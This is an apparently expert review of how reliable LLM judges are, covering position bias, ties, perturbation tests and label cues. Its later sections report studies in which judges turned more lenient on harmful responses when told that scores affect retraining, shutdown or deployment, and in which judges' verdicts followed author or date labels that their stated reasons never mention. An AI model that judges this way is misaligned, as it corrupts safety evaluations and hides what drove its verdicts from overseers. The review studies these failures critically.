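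Llama's results on unequal pairs show that it didn't ignore content entirely. When one answer met one more checklist item than the other, Llama picked the better answer 61% of the time, not much above the 50% it would get by always picking the same position. When the gap was five items, it picked the better answer every time. Position seems to have decided the verdict when the difference in content was small.

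### Position bias in larger and newer judges

Researchers measure position bias in two main ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Net position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from 0.5. If ties aren't allowed, a judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 100% and a net bias of 0.5. A judge that guesses has a flip rate of about 50% and a net bias of about zero, so a low net bias doesn't show that a judge is reading the answers.

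Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found net biases on MT-Bench ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Among models released in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. The median flip rate, measured for 16 of the judges, was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

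*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, shows that a judge can have a small preference for one position and still change its verdict often when the order is swapped. On average, its judges picked the first position in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second on 4.2%, but only 64.8% of their verdicts were consistent across the two orders.

A judge can also favour the second answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time, although the order was random and people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time.

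The prompt's layout can also reverse the direction. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, all cut to about a tenth of the article's length. The judges had to pick a winner, and they flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout.

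The highest flip rate came from DeepSeek V3.1 when the article appeared before the summaries. It picked the first position twice on 52% of pairs and the second position twice on 1%. Guessing would have produced a similar flip rate, but split about evenly between the two positions. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% for the first position and 26% for the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

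Zarei and colleagues think that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. That fits what Llama 3.1 8B did on the checklist pairs. But their data give the idea little direct support, since the pairs that flipped were barely more similar in content than the pairs that didn't.

A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This stops position from deciding the winner, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that it can also hide real preferences. A judge may have a real but weak preference for one answer, yet every pair on which its verdict flips is counted as showing no preference. The problem is worst for judges with a strong position bias. Under the paper's model, about 88% of one Gemma judge's choices followed the first position, which leaves few choices that could reveal a preference between the answers themselves.

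### A judge that always ties

A judge that always answers "tie" would pass every test that uses identical answers and show no position bias, so these tests need to be paired with a test in which one answer is better.

Usami and colleagues ran the two tests together on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels some answers to each question as better than others. The judge compared a better answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length, under both a neutral and a strict instruction. The neutral instruction was to choose the better response, or a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. The strict instruction was to choose a winner only if it had a material advantage, and a tie when the evidence was insufficient.

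| Judge and instruction | Winner picked between copies | Better answer | Tie | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 of 204 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 of 204 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 of 204 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 of 204 | 14 | 28 |

Neither judge ever picked a winner between identical answers, but the data are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. A judge that made this error with probability p would get through 102 independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^102, which is 5% when p is about 0.029.

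A judge counted as useful if the confidence interval for how often it picked the better answer had a lower end of at least 75%. Both judges passed under the neutral instruction and failed under the strict one, where the lower ends were 53.9% for Qwen2.5 and 74.5% for Qwen3.6. The duplicate test alone did not reveal this difference.

The two failures aren't equally serious. Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by half a percentage point, and it made more wrong choices as well as more ties. Qwen2.5 made far more ties but fewer than half as many wrong choices. Some of those ties may have been correct under the instruction, since an answer can be better without having a material advantage. If a wrong choice is much worse than a tie, the strict version of Qwen2.5 could be the better judge.

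A judge can also usually pick the better answer but fail the test on identical pairs. When Usami and colleagues ran the same items on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the neutral instruction, it picked the better answer 89% of the time but picked a winner in 2 of the 102 identical pairs. With two errors, the true error rate could be as high as 6%, so the judge didn't meet their standard, which required showing that the rate was below 5%.

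A judge can pass both tests overall and still do badly on one kind of item. On 485 further items, Qwen3.5 35B never picked a winner between identical copies, and it picked the better answer 86% of the time under the neutral instruction and 80% under the strict one. But on the items about following precise instructions, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons under the strict instruction.

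The best evidence that a judge can pass both tests comes from computer programs, because two differently written programs can be shown to do the same thing. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 sets of three short programs: a correct one, an equivalent one written differently, and a faulty one. They confirmed which programs were equivalent by running them on every input in a limited range. Three judges (Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super) declared a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs, in both orders and under both instructions. All three also passed the usefulness test, and gpt-oss-120b picked the correct program over the faulty one every time. The programs came from eight simple templates, so this was an easy test, but a judge that always declared a tie or always chose by position would have failed it.

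Ties also complicate attempts to correct position bias. Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal, and total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings, mostly because judges declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% because having the option changed its other choices.

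The judges did better when they assessed four criteria separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them, and could call a tie. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when they assessed the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. But much of the improvement came from declining to choose. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they couldn't tell how many of those ties were right.

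Frequent ties are a problem when a judge has to select the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that the model used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, and the top score was shared 99% of the time, so choosing among the tied answers was effectively random.

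### Reading a verdict before the judge has written it

Sometimes the apparent bias comes partly from how researchers read the verdict. A language model writes in units called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a score for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore get a verdict by comparing the scores for, say, "X" and "Y" at the start of the judge's reply, which takes less computation than having the judge write the reply. Bai and colleagues obtained their constitutional AI labels in a similar way.

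This is reasonable if the judge was about to write its verdict. If it was about to start analysing the answers, the comparison still produces an X or a Y, even though the judge hasn't reached a verdict.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how this affects position bias. They asked five small open judges to reply with exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters often didn't comply. On 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, depending on the model and the answer labels, the judge would have started with something other than a verdict in at least one of the two answer orders.

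Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 of these uncommitted pairs and read each verdict in both ways. The early reading flipped with the order of the answers on 829 pairs (89.7%), and 827 of those flips came from choosing the first position twice. When the judges could write a full reply, their verdicts flipped on 439 pairs (47.5%).

The judges' accuracy on these pairs was close to chance in both cases, and a flip rate of 47.5% is about what guessing would produce. But the early reading made them look as if they had a rule of picking the first answer, which they mostly didn't do when they could finish their replies. For Qwen3 8B with the labels X and Y, the early reading gave a flip rate of 73% on all of JudgeBench. The rate fell to 51% when the judge was allowed to write a reply wherever it hadn't started with a verdict.

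Checking accuracy wouldn't usually reveal the problem. The two methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions, because when the judge can't decide between two answers, forcing a choice is right about as often as letting it guess. The distortion mainly affects people testing a judge for bias.

It is hard to predict how often this happens. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3 8B started with a verdict in both orders from 51% to 68%. On LLMBar, a benchmark with shorter and simpler comparisons, Qwen3 8B always started with a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini started with one on at least 97% of JudgeBench pairs, which left too few other pairs to show whether early reading distorts their results in the same way.

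In up to 5.5% of pairs where the judge began with a verdict of X or Y, its written conclusion favoured the other answer. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge starts with a verdict alongside any measurement of its position bias. Measuring this frequency requires only the scores for the first token, without human labels or written replies.

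## Adding known errors and checking whether the score falls

Tests with identical or irrelevant answers can expose a judge's basic mistakes, but they can't show whether it detects a wrong date in an otherwise good answer. Researchers check this with a perturbation test, in which they add an error to a good answer and see whether its score falls. The test doesn't require human ratings, because the researchers already know which version is worse.

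### Building the test

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, and one answer says that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. A researcher introduces an error that matters under the rubric by changing 1969 to 1972, and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Someone confirms that the edited answer is worse. The judge then scores both versions, and the researcher compares any drop in score with how much the score varies when the judge scores the same text repeatedly.

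The confirmation step is easy to neglect. If the answer mentions the date twice and the edit changes only one mention, the answer contradicts itself, and a judge could spot that without knowing anything about Apollo 11. To avoid this problem when altering source documents, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) requires the editing model to pick a value that the answer depends on and rewrite every passage that states or implies it. Each edit then goes through five checks, including whether the new value is of the same type as the old one.

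The original answer must also score high enough that its score can fall. *MAWILE*, a tool for testing judges (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), adds errors only to answers that passed or scored above the bottom of the scale. It doesn't use damaging edits to test judges that compare two answers, because a damaged answer may still be better than the other one.

Each edit that adds an error should be paired with a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, to show how the judge reacts to a change that isn't an error. Repeated runs on the original text can't show this, and the reaction may not be random. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 passages about pairs of people. Four judges decided whether each passage supported a stereotype-related claim about one person, the other or neither. At a realistic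 level of noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B changed between 4% and 12%, depending on the type of noise. In the most lopsided case, changes from "neither" to one of the people were 120 times as common as the reverse. If an error is inserted clumsily, the clumsiness alone could therefore move the score in a consistent direction.

### Measuring the fall

The simplest measure is the mean score drop. If sᵢ is the score of original answer i and sᵢ′ is the score of its damaged version, the mean drop over n answers is

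Δ = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ′).

The detection rate is the share of damaged answers whose score falls by more than some threshold. When the error is added at several levels of severity, researchers can also calculate the rank correlation between severity and score drop. It is 1 if every more severe error causes a larger drop and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

A drop in the score can be statistically clear but practically useless. Suppose the mean over 100 answers falls from 4.2 to 4.1, and each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Averaging over 100 answers gives a standard error of 0.42 / √100, or about 0.042. The fall is about 2.4 times the standard error, so it probably isn't noise.

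But if every answer's true score falls by 0.1 and the noise follows a bell curve, the damaged version gets the lower score only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. To detect the fall in a single answer with similar confidence, the judge would have to score each version about 100 times.

A very different judge could produce the same mean drop by taking a full point off ten of the damaged answers and nothing off the other 90. This judge reliably catches one kind of error and misses the rest, which someone would discover only by looking at the individual answers.

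The detection rate can mislead too. If any fall counts as a detection, a judge that ignores the error will appear to detect it about half the time, because random variation lowers scores as often as it raises them. In the example above, requiring a fall of at least 0.7 would reduce these false detections to about 5%. Whole-number scores produce more ties and so fewer false detections, but they don't eliminate them. A simple remedy is to count how often the score also falls by the required amount after harmless edits, and to report both rates.

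### The FBI checklist

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a large test of this kind called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then inserted 22 kinds of error into its answers. These included factual errors (1987 changed to 1887), mathematical errors (πr² replaced with 2πr), spelling mistakes, events out of order and failures to follow the requested format.

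Graduate students compared each edited answer with the original and classified the edit as damaging, harmless or invalid. The check was necessary because GPT-4 Turbo sometimes explained an error it hadn't inserted. The final set had 1,884 damaging edits and 516 harmless ones, which included paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The five judges, all in common use at the time, missed more than half of the errors on average, even with the best prompts. They performed poorly on spelling and grammar as well as on subtler faults, and did better when given a reference answer.

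In some cases, the judge described the error in its explanation but gave the same score as before. A person reading the explanation would learn about the error, but training a model on the score wouldn't penalize it. Researchers with access to the judge's internals can try to trace where an inserted error stops affecting the computation.

These results describe judges from early 2024, but the checklist's design is still useful because it reports each kind of error separately and includes harmless edits.

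### What newer judges miss

*Judge Reliability Harness*, from March 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges, with much larger changes. A model rewrote responses so that they clearly broke the rubric or deserved the opposite verdict. On ten responses from FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the judges gave the expected verdict 30% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge.

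Ten responses are too few to measure the judges' success rates precisely, though the results seem poor for such obvious changes. A judge that got five right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The harmless edits don't help much with interpreting the results either. The judges averaged 57.5% on paraphrases, but the tool counts whether a verdict matches the expected label, not whether it changed. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict on the original and the paraphrase therefore fails the test, even though the paraphrase had no effect on it.

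The harness also tested judges on logs of AI agents at work. A model edited 16 logs so that the agent broke a rule, and human reviewers had to correct 14 of them because the model's safety restrictions interfered. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed 5 of the 16 violations and the other three judges missed 2 each, a difference too small to rank the judges.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses a program to cut off the end of an answer, shuffle its sentences, change numbers, delete names, or pad it with repeated sentences. The judge then compares the original with the damaged version in both orders. In June 2026, KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, a small 2024 model, as the judge. Excluding ties, the model preferred the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs.

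The method requires no labeling, but it assumes that every edit does some damage. An answer without digits has no numbers to corrupt. The program may also miss names in Hindi and Arabic, because it finds names partly by their capital letters and these languages have none. If an edit changes nothing, the judge is comparing two identical answers, and neither choice is correct. The test also started from only ten answers per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

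The September 2026 results from Hassell and colleagues are more informative about recent judges. They first ran each judge repeatedly on unedited items, then applied harmless and damaging edits. A separate model reviewed the edits that needed checking and discarded any that didn't have the intended effect. The table shows the results (%) when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 wrote the edits. On MT-Bench the judges scored conversations from 1 to 10, and on GSM8K they marked solutions to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect.

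| Task and judge | Accuracy on unedited items | Verdict changed on a repeat | Verdict changed by a harmless edit | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 65.4 |
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 68.9 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 53.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 67.6 |
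| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

On arithmetic, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were right about at least 96% of the unedited solutions but missed 45% and 32% of the damaged ones, respectively. Gemma 3 4B, a small 2025 model, missed more than 90%. Some of these misses may have been reasonable, because the tool's standard edits include changes that don't necessarily make a solution wrong, such as breaking a formatting requirement. Still, high accuracy on ordinary solutions didn't guarantee that a judge would notice new faults.

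On MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest of the three models under harmless edits and also the worst at detecting damage. The MT-Bench detection rates are probably somewhat too high, because any fall in the score counted as a detection, while a change of up to one point after a harmless edit counted as no change. Small random falls could therefore have raised the detection rates without making the models look less steady.

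Detection varied greatly with the kind of error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an overall detection rate of 68.9%, but it missed every format violation on MT-Bench. It did much better when the edit added to the user's request a requirement that the existing answer didn't meet.

### Repeatable scores that don't respond to evidence

A power-line inspection study shows that a judge can be repeatable without being sensitive. In *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*, Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow, sun glare or shadow to aerial photographs at three strengths. A small vision model then marked the power lines in the photographs, and GPT-4o scored the markings from 1 to 5.

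GPT-4o gave the same score in all five runs for 81% of the clean photographs and 91% of the foggy ones. Its scores were more consistent for the foggy photographs because the vision model often found few or no lines in them, and an almost empty marking is easy to score.

The next table shows the mean score drops from the clean photographs, with the rank correlations that follow from them.

| Added condition | Mild | Medium | Severe | Rank correlation |
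|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 3.12 | 3.14 | 3.12 | −0.5 |
| Rain | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Sun glare | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Shadow | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −1 |

Fog has a negative rank correlation even though it caused by far the largest drops. Mild fog already lowered the score by more than three points out of a possible four, so the differences between the levels are tiny. The perfect correlations for rain and snow are also weak evidence, because three numbers in random order have a one in six chance of being in the right order. The size of the drops is more useful here than the correlation.

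The shadow result could mean that GPT-4o failed to detect worsening markings, or that the vision model marked the lines equally well at all three shadow levels, in which case the scores should have stayed about the same. Hossain and colleagues' severity scale measures the weather, not the quality of the markings GPT-4o was scoring. The human markings supplied with the photographs could have settled this, but they didn't report how accurate the vision model's markings were at each level.

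### Removing evidence in steps

Researchers can also gradually weaken the case for a verdict, which gives more information than deleting a whole question or source. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with judges that check whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. Each judge sees both records and rates a decision about them from 0 to 10.

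They took 500 correctly matched pairs from each of three database combinations and removed 30% and then 50% of the evidence. As a harmless control, they shuffled its order instead. Claude Opus 4.7, given a long prompt that told it to rely only on the evidence shown, had the following mean score drops.

| Databases | 30% removed | 50% removed | Order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia and Wikidata (general) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
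| DBpedia and YAGO (general) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| MeSH and SNOMED CT (medical) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

On the general databases, the score fell further as more evidence was removed, and shuffling had almost no effect. The medical scores fell more, but shuffling alone lowered them by 0.52, so the missing evidence might explain only about 0.1 of the drop. Without the shuffling control, Claude would seem most sensitive to missing evidence on the medical databases.

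The prompt also mattered. With a short prompt that lacked detailed instructions, removing 30% and 50% of the evidence from the DBpedia and Wikidata pairs lowered Claude's scores by only 0.03 and 0.02.

Small drops aren't necessarily a fault. All the pairs were true matches, the names were still there, and half of the evidence may have been enough to establish a match. When Ravideshik and Kejriwal replaced the names in the medical records with anonymous labels, Claude's mean score under the long prompt fell by 3.9 points, and 69% of pairs lost more than two points. The judge's ranking of the pairs also changed almost completely, with a rank correlation of only 0.06 between the scores before and after.

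They describe this as reliance on a shortcut, but a shared name is real evidence that two records match, so a judge should become less confident without it. The result does show that the names influenced the medical scores far more than half of the other evidence did.

### When a missed error isn't the judge's fault

A score that doesn't fall may be correct if the rubric doesn't cover the error. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by designing the error to violate one criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using individual criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. For each criterion, Mistral 7B wrote one answer intended to satisfy it and one intended to violate it. Qwen2.5 7B, as the judge, reversed its verdict as expected on only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

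This fixes the problem of an irrelevant error, but the test still depends on one answer satisfying the criterion and the other violating it. Mistral 7B is a small model and may have written some answers that did the opposite. Bagaria and colleagues checked the answers but acknowledge that mistakes in writing them and ambiguous criteria may explain some of the failures. The result is good evidence of a problem with this judge, though the true rate of missed violations could be lower than 62.3%.

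Edits written by a model can also make a judge look better than it is. An inserted sentence may differ in style from its surroundings, so a judge could lower its score because of the style without detecting the error. Xu and Gao's word-based classifier found the inserted error in all 311 agent logs, which shows how obvious such traces can be. A harmless rewrite by the same model helps control for this, especially if it changes the same sentence by about the same amount.

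The choice of editing model can greatly affect the results. When Hassell and colleagues replaced Kimi K3 with Qwen 3.8 Max as the editor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's detection rate on GSM8K fell from 67.6% to 48.6%. Across all judges that received damaging edits, detection differed by an average of 7.5 points between the two editors, compared with 0.5 points for changes after harmless edits. One editor may have written subtler errors, or the other may have left more obvious traces. A detection rate therefore depends on the particular set of errors as well as the judge.

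A judge that catches obvious errors may still miss subtle ones. KC chose edits that were almost certain to make an answer worse, and acknowledges that they don't cover slight factual errors or made-up claims that read fluently. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, judges changed their verdict on fewer than a third of the edits that made a scientific claim go beyond its evidence.

Averages can also hide individual answers that a judge handles very badly. When Hassell and colleagues reordered the rubric's criteria in the MT-Bench tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts changed on 15.9% of items, but its average score for one item fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

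A panel of judges can still be wrong if its members miss the same errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026) found that the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items based on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They then estimated the risk of error for each item without using the correct answers. The estimate combined the panel's uncertainty, how well each judge's confidence matched the other judges' verdicts, and how much the verdicts changed after edits such as swapping the order of the two answers.

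In the half of the items with the lowest estimated risk, the majority of judges was still wrong 6.2% of the time. In most of these cases the judges looked confident and stable, so checking their agreement would have raised little suspicion. Researchers can expose such cases by inserting errors, because they then know what the judges should have noticed. This works only if the results list the items on which none of the scores fell.

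## Changing irrelevant details and comparing verdicts with stated reasons

Researchers can also test invariance by keeping the judged text the same and changing a surrounding detail that shouldn't matter, such as a note about who wrote it. If the note changes the verdicts, they can check the accuracy of the judge's written reasons by looking for the note in them.

### Swapping labels

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection of beginner-level explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The labels gave each answer's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. For example, the prompt might say after the two answers that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. The judge picked the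 better answer and gave a brief reason, then did the same with the labels swapped.

They report two measures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's reasons that mention the label. They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but their tables give a net figure:

V = P(first answer wins | labels a, b) − P(first answer wins | labels b, a).

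In *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study of two judges by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled "new" and 42% of the time when it was labelled "old", a shift of 30 points. This could have happened if 30 of the 100 verdicts flipped towards the new label, or if 35 flipped towards it and 5 away from it. The net shift is therefore a lower bound on the number of flips.

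The table shows the 2026 results for creative writing, in percent. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025. A positive shift means the judge favoured the new, educated or human label over the old, uneducated or language-model one.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned | Source: shift | Source: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 16 | 0 |
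| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 | 11 | 0 |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts followed the date label on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, and it never mentioned the date. Age labels had a smaller effect, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 29 points towards the supposedly older author. None of the six judges mentioned age when judging creative writing.

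With only 100 pairs, chance alone can produce small shifts. If 20 verdicts flip in random directions, the net shift will typically be four or five points from zero. The shifts for gender labels ranged from about −6 to 4 with no consistent direction, which fits chance. But a net shift near zero doesn't prove that gender labels had no effect, because flips towards each gender would cancel out.

### Whether the reasons mention the label

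On the factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points respectively. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B never mentioned it, and their verdicts shifted by similar amounts, 30 and 37 points. How often a judge mentioned the date therefore revealed little about how much the date affected its verdicts.

Judges also mentioned labels that had no clear effect. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen3 235B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons on factual questions and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, with net shifts of only −3 and 0 points. So whether a judge mentions a label isn't good evidence of whether the label influenced its verdict.

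Another weakness of the acknowledgment rate is that it covers every reason the judge gave, including those for verdicts that didn't change. If Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, it could have done so in nearly all of the flipped cases or in hardly any. The rate among pairs whose verdict flipped would be more useful.

The prompt's format also matters because it put the chosen answer before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have helped produce it. The judge may have considered the same points internally before choosing, but the written reason doesn't establish that.

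Some of these labels may also be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, so a judge that believed the label would have some reason to prefer the newer answer. This reason is weaker for stories, since their date is little evidence of their quality, but the judges mentioned the date least when evaluating stories.

### Telling a judge what its scores will be used for

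The irrelevant detail can also concern the evaluation itself. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses came in four types: good answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals, and openly harmful answers. The judges were Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

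Each judge evaluated every response under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three added that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently shut down, or that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that telling judges about the consequences of their verdicts makes them more lenient. In their headline result, the share of subtly harmful responses that DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points, from 33.1% to 23.3%. The abstract links this fall to the threat of retraining or shutdown, but the detailed results show that it occurred when the prompt promised deployment for high scores. The threat of retraining lowered the share by 7.1 points and the threat of shutdown by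 2.3.

The paper also reports falls larger than 9.8 points. On MT-Bench, the promise of deployment lowered DeepSeek-V3's figure for flawed answers by 12.5 points. A 30-point fall for DeepSeek-R1 is based on only about ten answers.

The typical effect was much smaller. The paper reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and prompt, across two safety benchmarks (HarmBench and WildGuard), but averaging its detailed results for the same benchmarks gives falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, prompt, benchmark and response type, the unsafe rate fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. When the prompt promised deployment, DeepSeek-R1 became more lenient on HarmBench's subtly harmful responses but slightly stricter on all four response types in WildGuard.

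There is probably a small tendency towards leniency, but the experiment doesn't show that the stakes caused it. All three added passages also told the judge that it was taking part in an important evaluation, and the promise of deployment moved verdicts in much the same direction as the threats did. A neutral passage of similar length would have helped to separate the effect of the stakes from that of any extra context. Leniency can also mean fewer errors, as when Qwen2.5 called 7.3% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe instead of 10%.

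Gupta and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the consequences by searching its reasoning for terms such as "retrain", "permanently", "production" and "consequence". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments. This is surprising, because a model discussing harmful answers would probably sometimes use the word "consequence" for unrelated reasons. Running the search on reasoning known to contain these terms would show whether it worked. Even a working search could miss a paraphrase, so the result doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the influence was invisible in the reasoning.

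### Explanations that change with the label

A label can affect the explanation even when the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) with five small open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In most tests, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair, with the same content in different words. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with one summary attributed to a language model and the other to older software, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge.

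When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations still differed from the unlabelled ones by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). These values are hard to take literally, because under the paper's formula they would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries were nearly opposite. The paper's tests with padded or more confident wording gave distances of only 0.08 to 0.28.

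In another test, the judges gave a verdict with swapped labels and were then told the supposedly correct labels. They changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time. When they first had to write down evidence for each criterion and base their scores only on those notes, they did so 5% to 22% of the time.

Another of the paper's results counts against the explanation that the judges were following the labels. A judge that followed them should have moved towards the summary that the labels favoured under both arrangements of labels. With the first arrangement, all the movement away from the unlabelled verdicts went towards the favoured summary, but with the labels swapped, almost none did. Some verdicts may have changed only because the judge was asked again. Asking a second time without new information would have tested this.

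Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or measure of variation between runs, so small differences between the judges mean little. With the simple prompt, padding one summary with redundant text shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 points. The shift grew to between 9 and 14 points when the prompt asked the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With the fixed-notes version, it was 2 points or less. A longer, more organised explanation therefore didn't by itself make the verdict depend more on content.

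### Verdicts that the rubric scores don't explain

Many judges score several criteria before giving an overall verdict, which makes the verdict look as if it follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

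o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, each β is its weight, and ε is whatever the scores don't explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The share of variation that neither version explained was 26.2% for GPT-4o mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.9% for QwQ-32B and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1 32B. Without written reasoning, the last two rose to about 60% and to between 87.4% and 90.5%.

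The judges may have relied on their own scores despite these figures, because the prompt told them to decide how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. Suppose a judge goes entirely by correctness on maths questions and entirely by style on poems, half the tasks are of each kind, and the two scores are unrelated and each either +1 or −1. The best single formula then gives both criteria a weight of 0.5 and explains only half of the variation in the verdicts, even though every verdict follows exactly from the scores.

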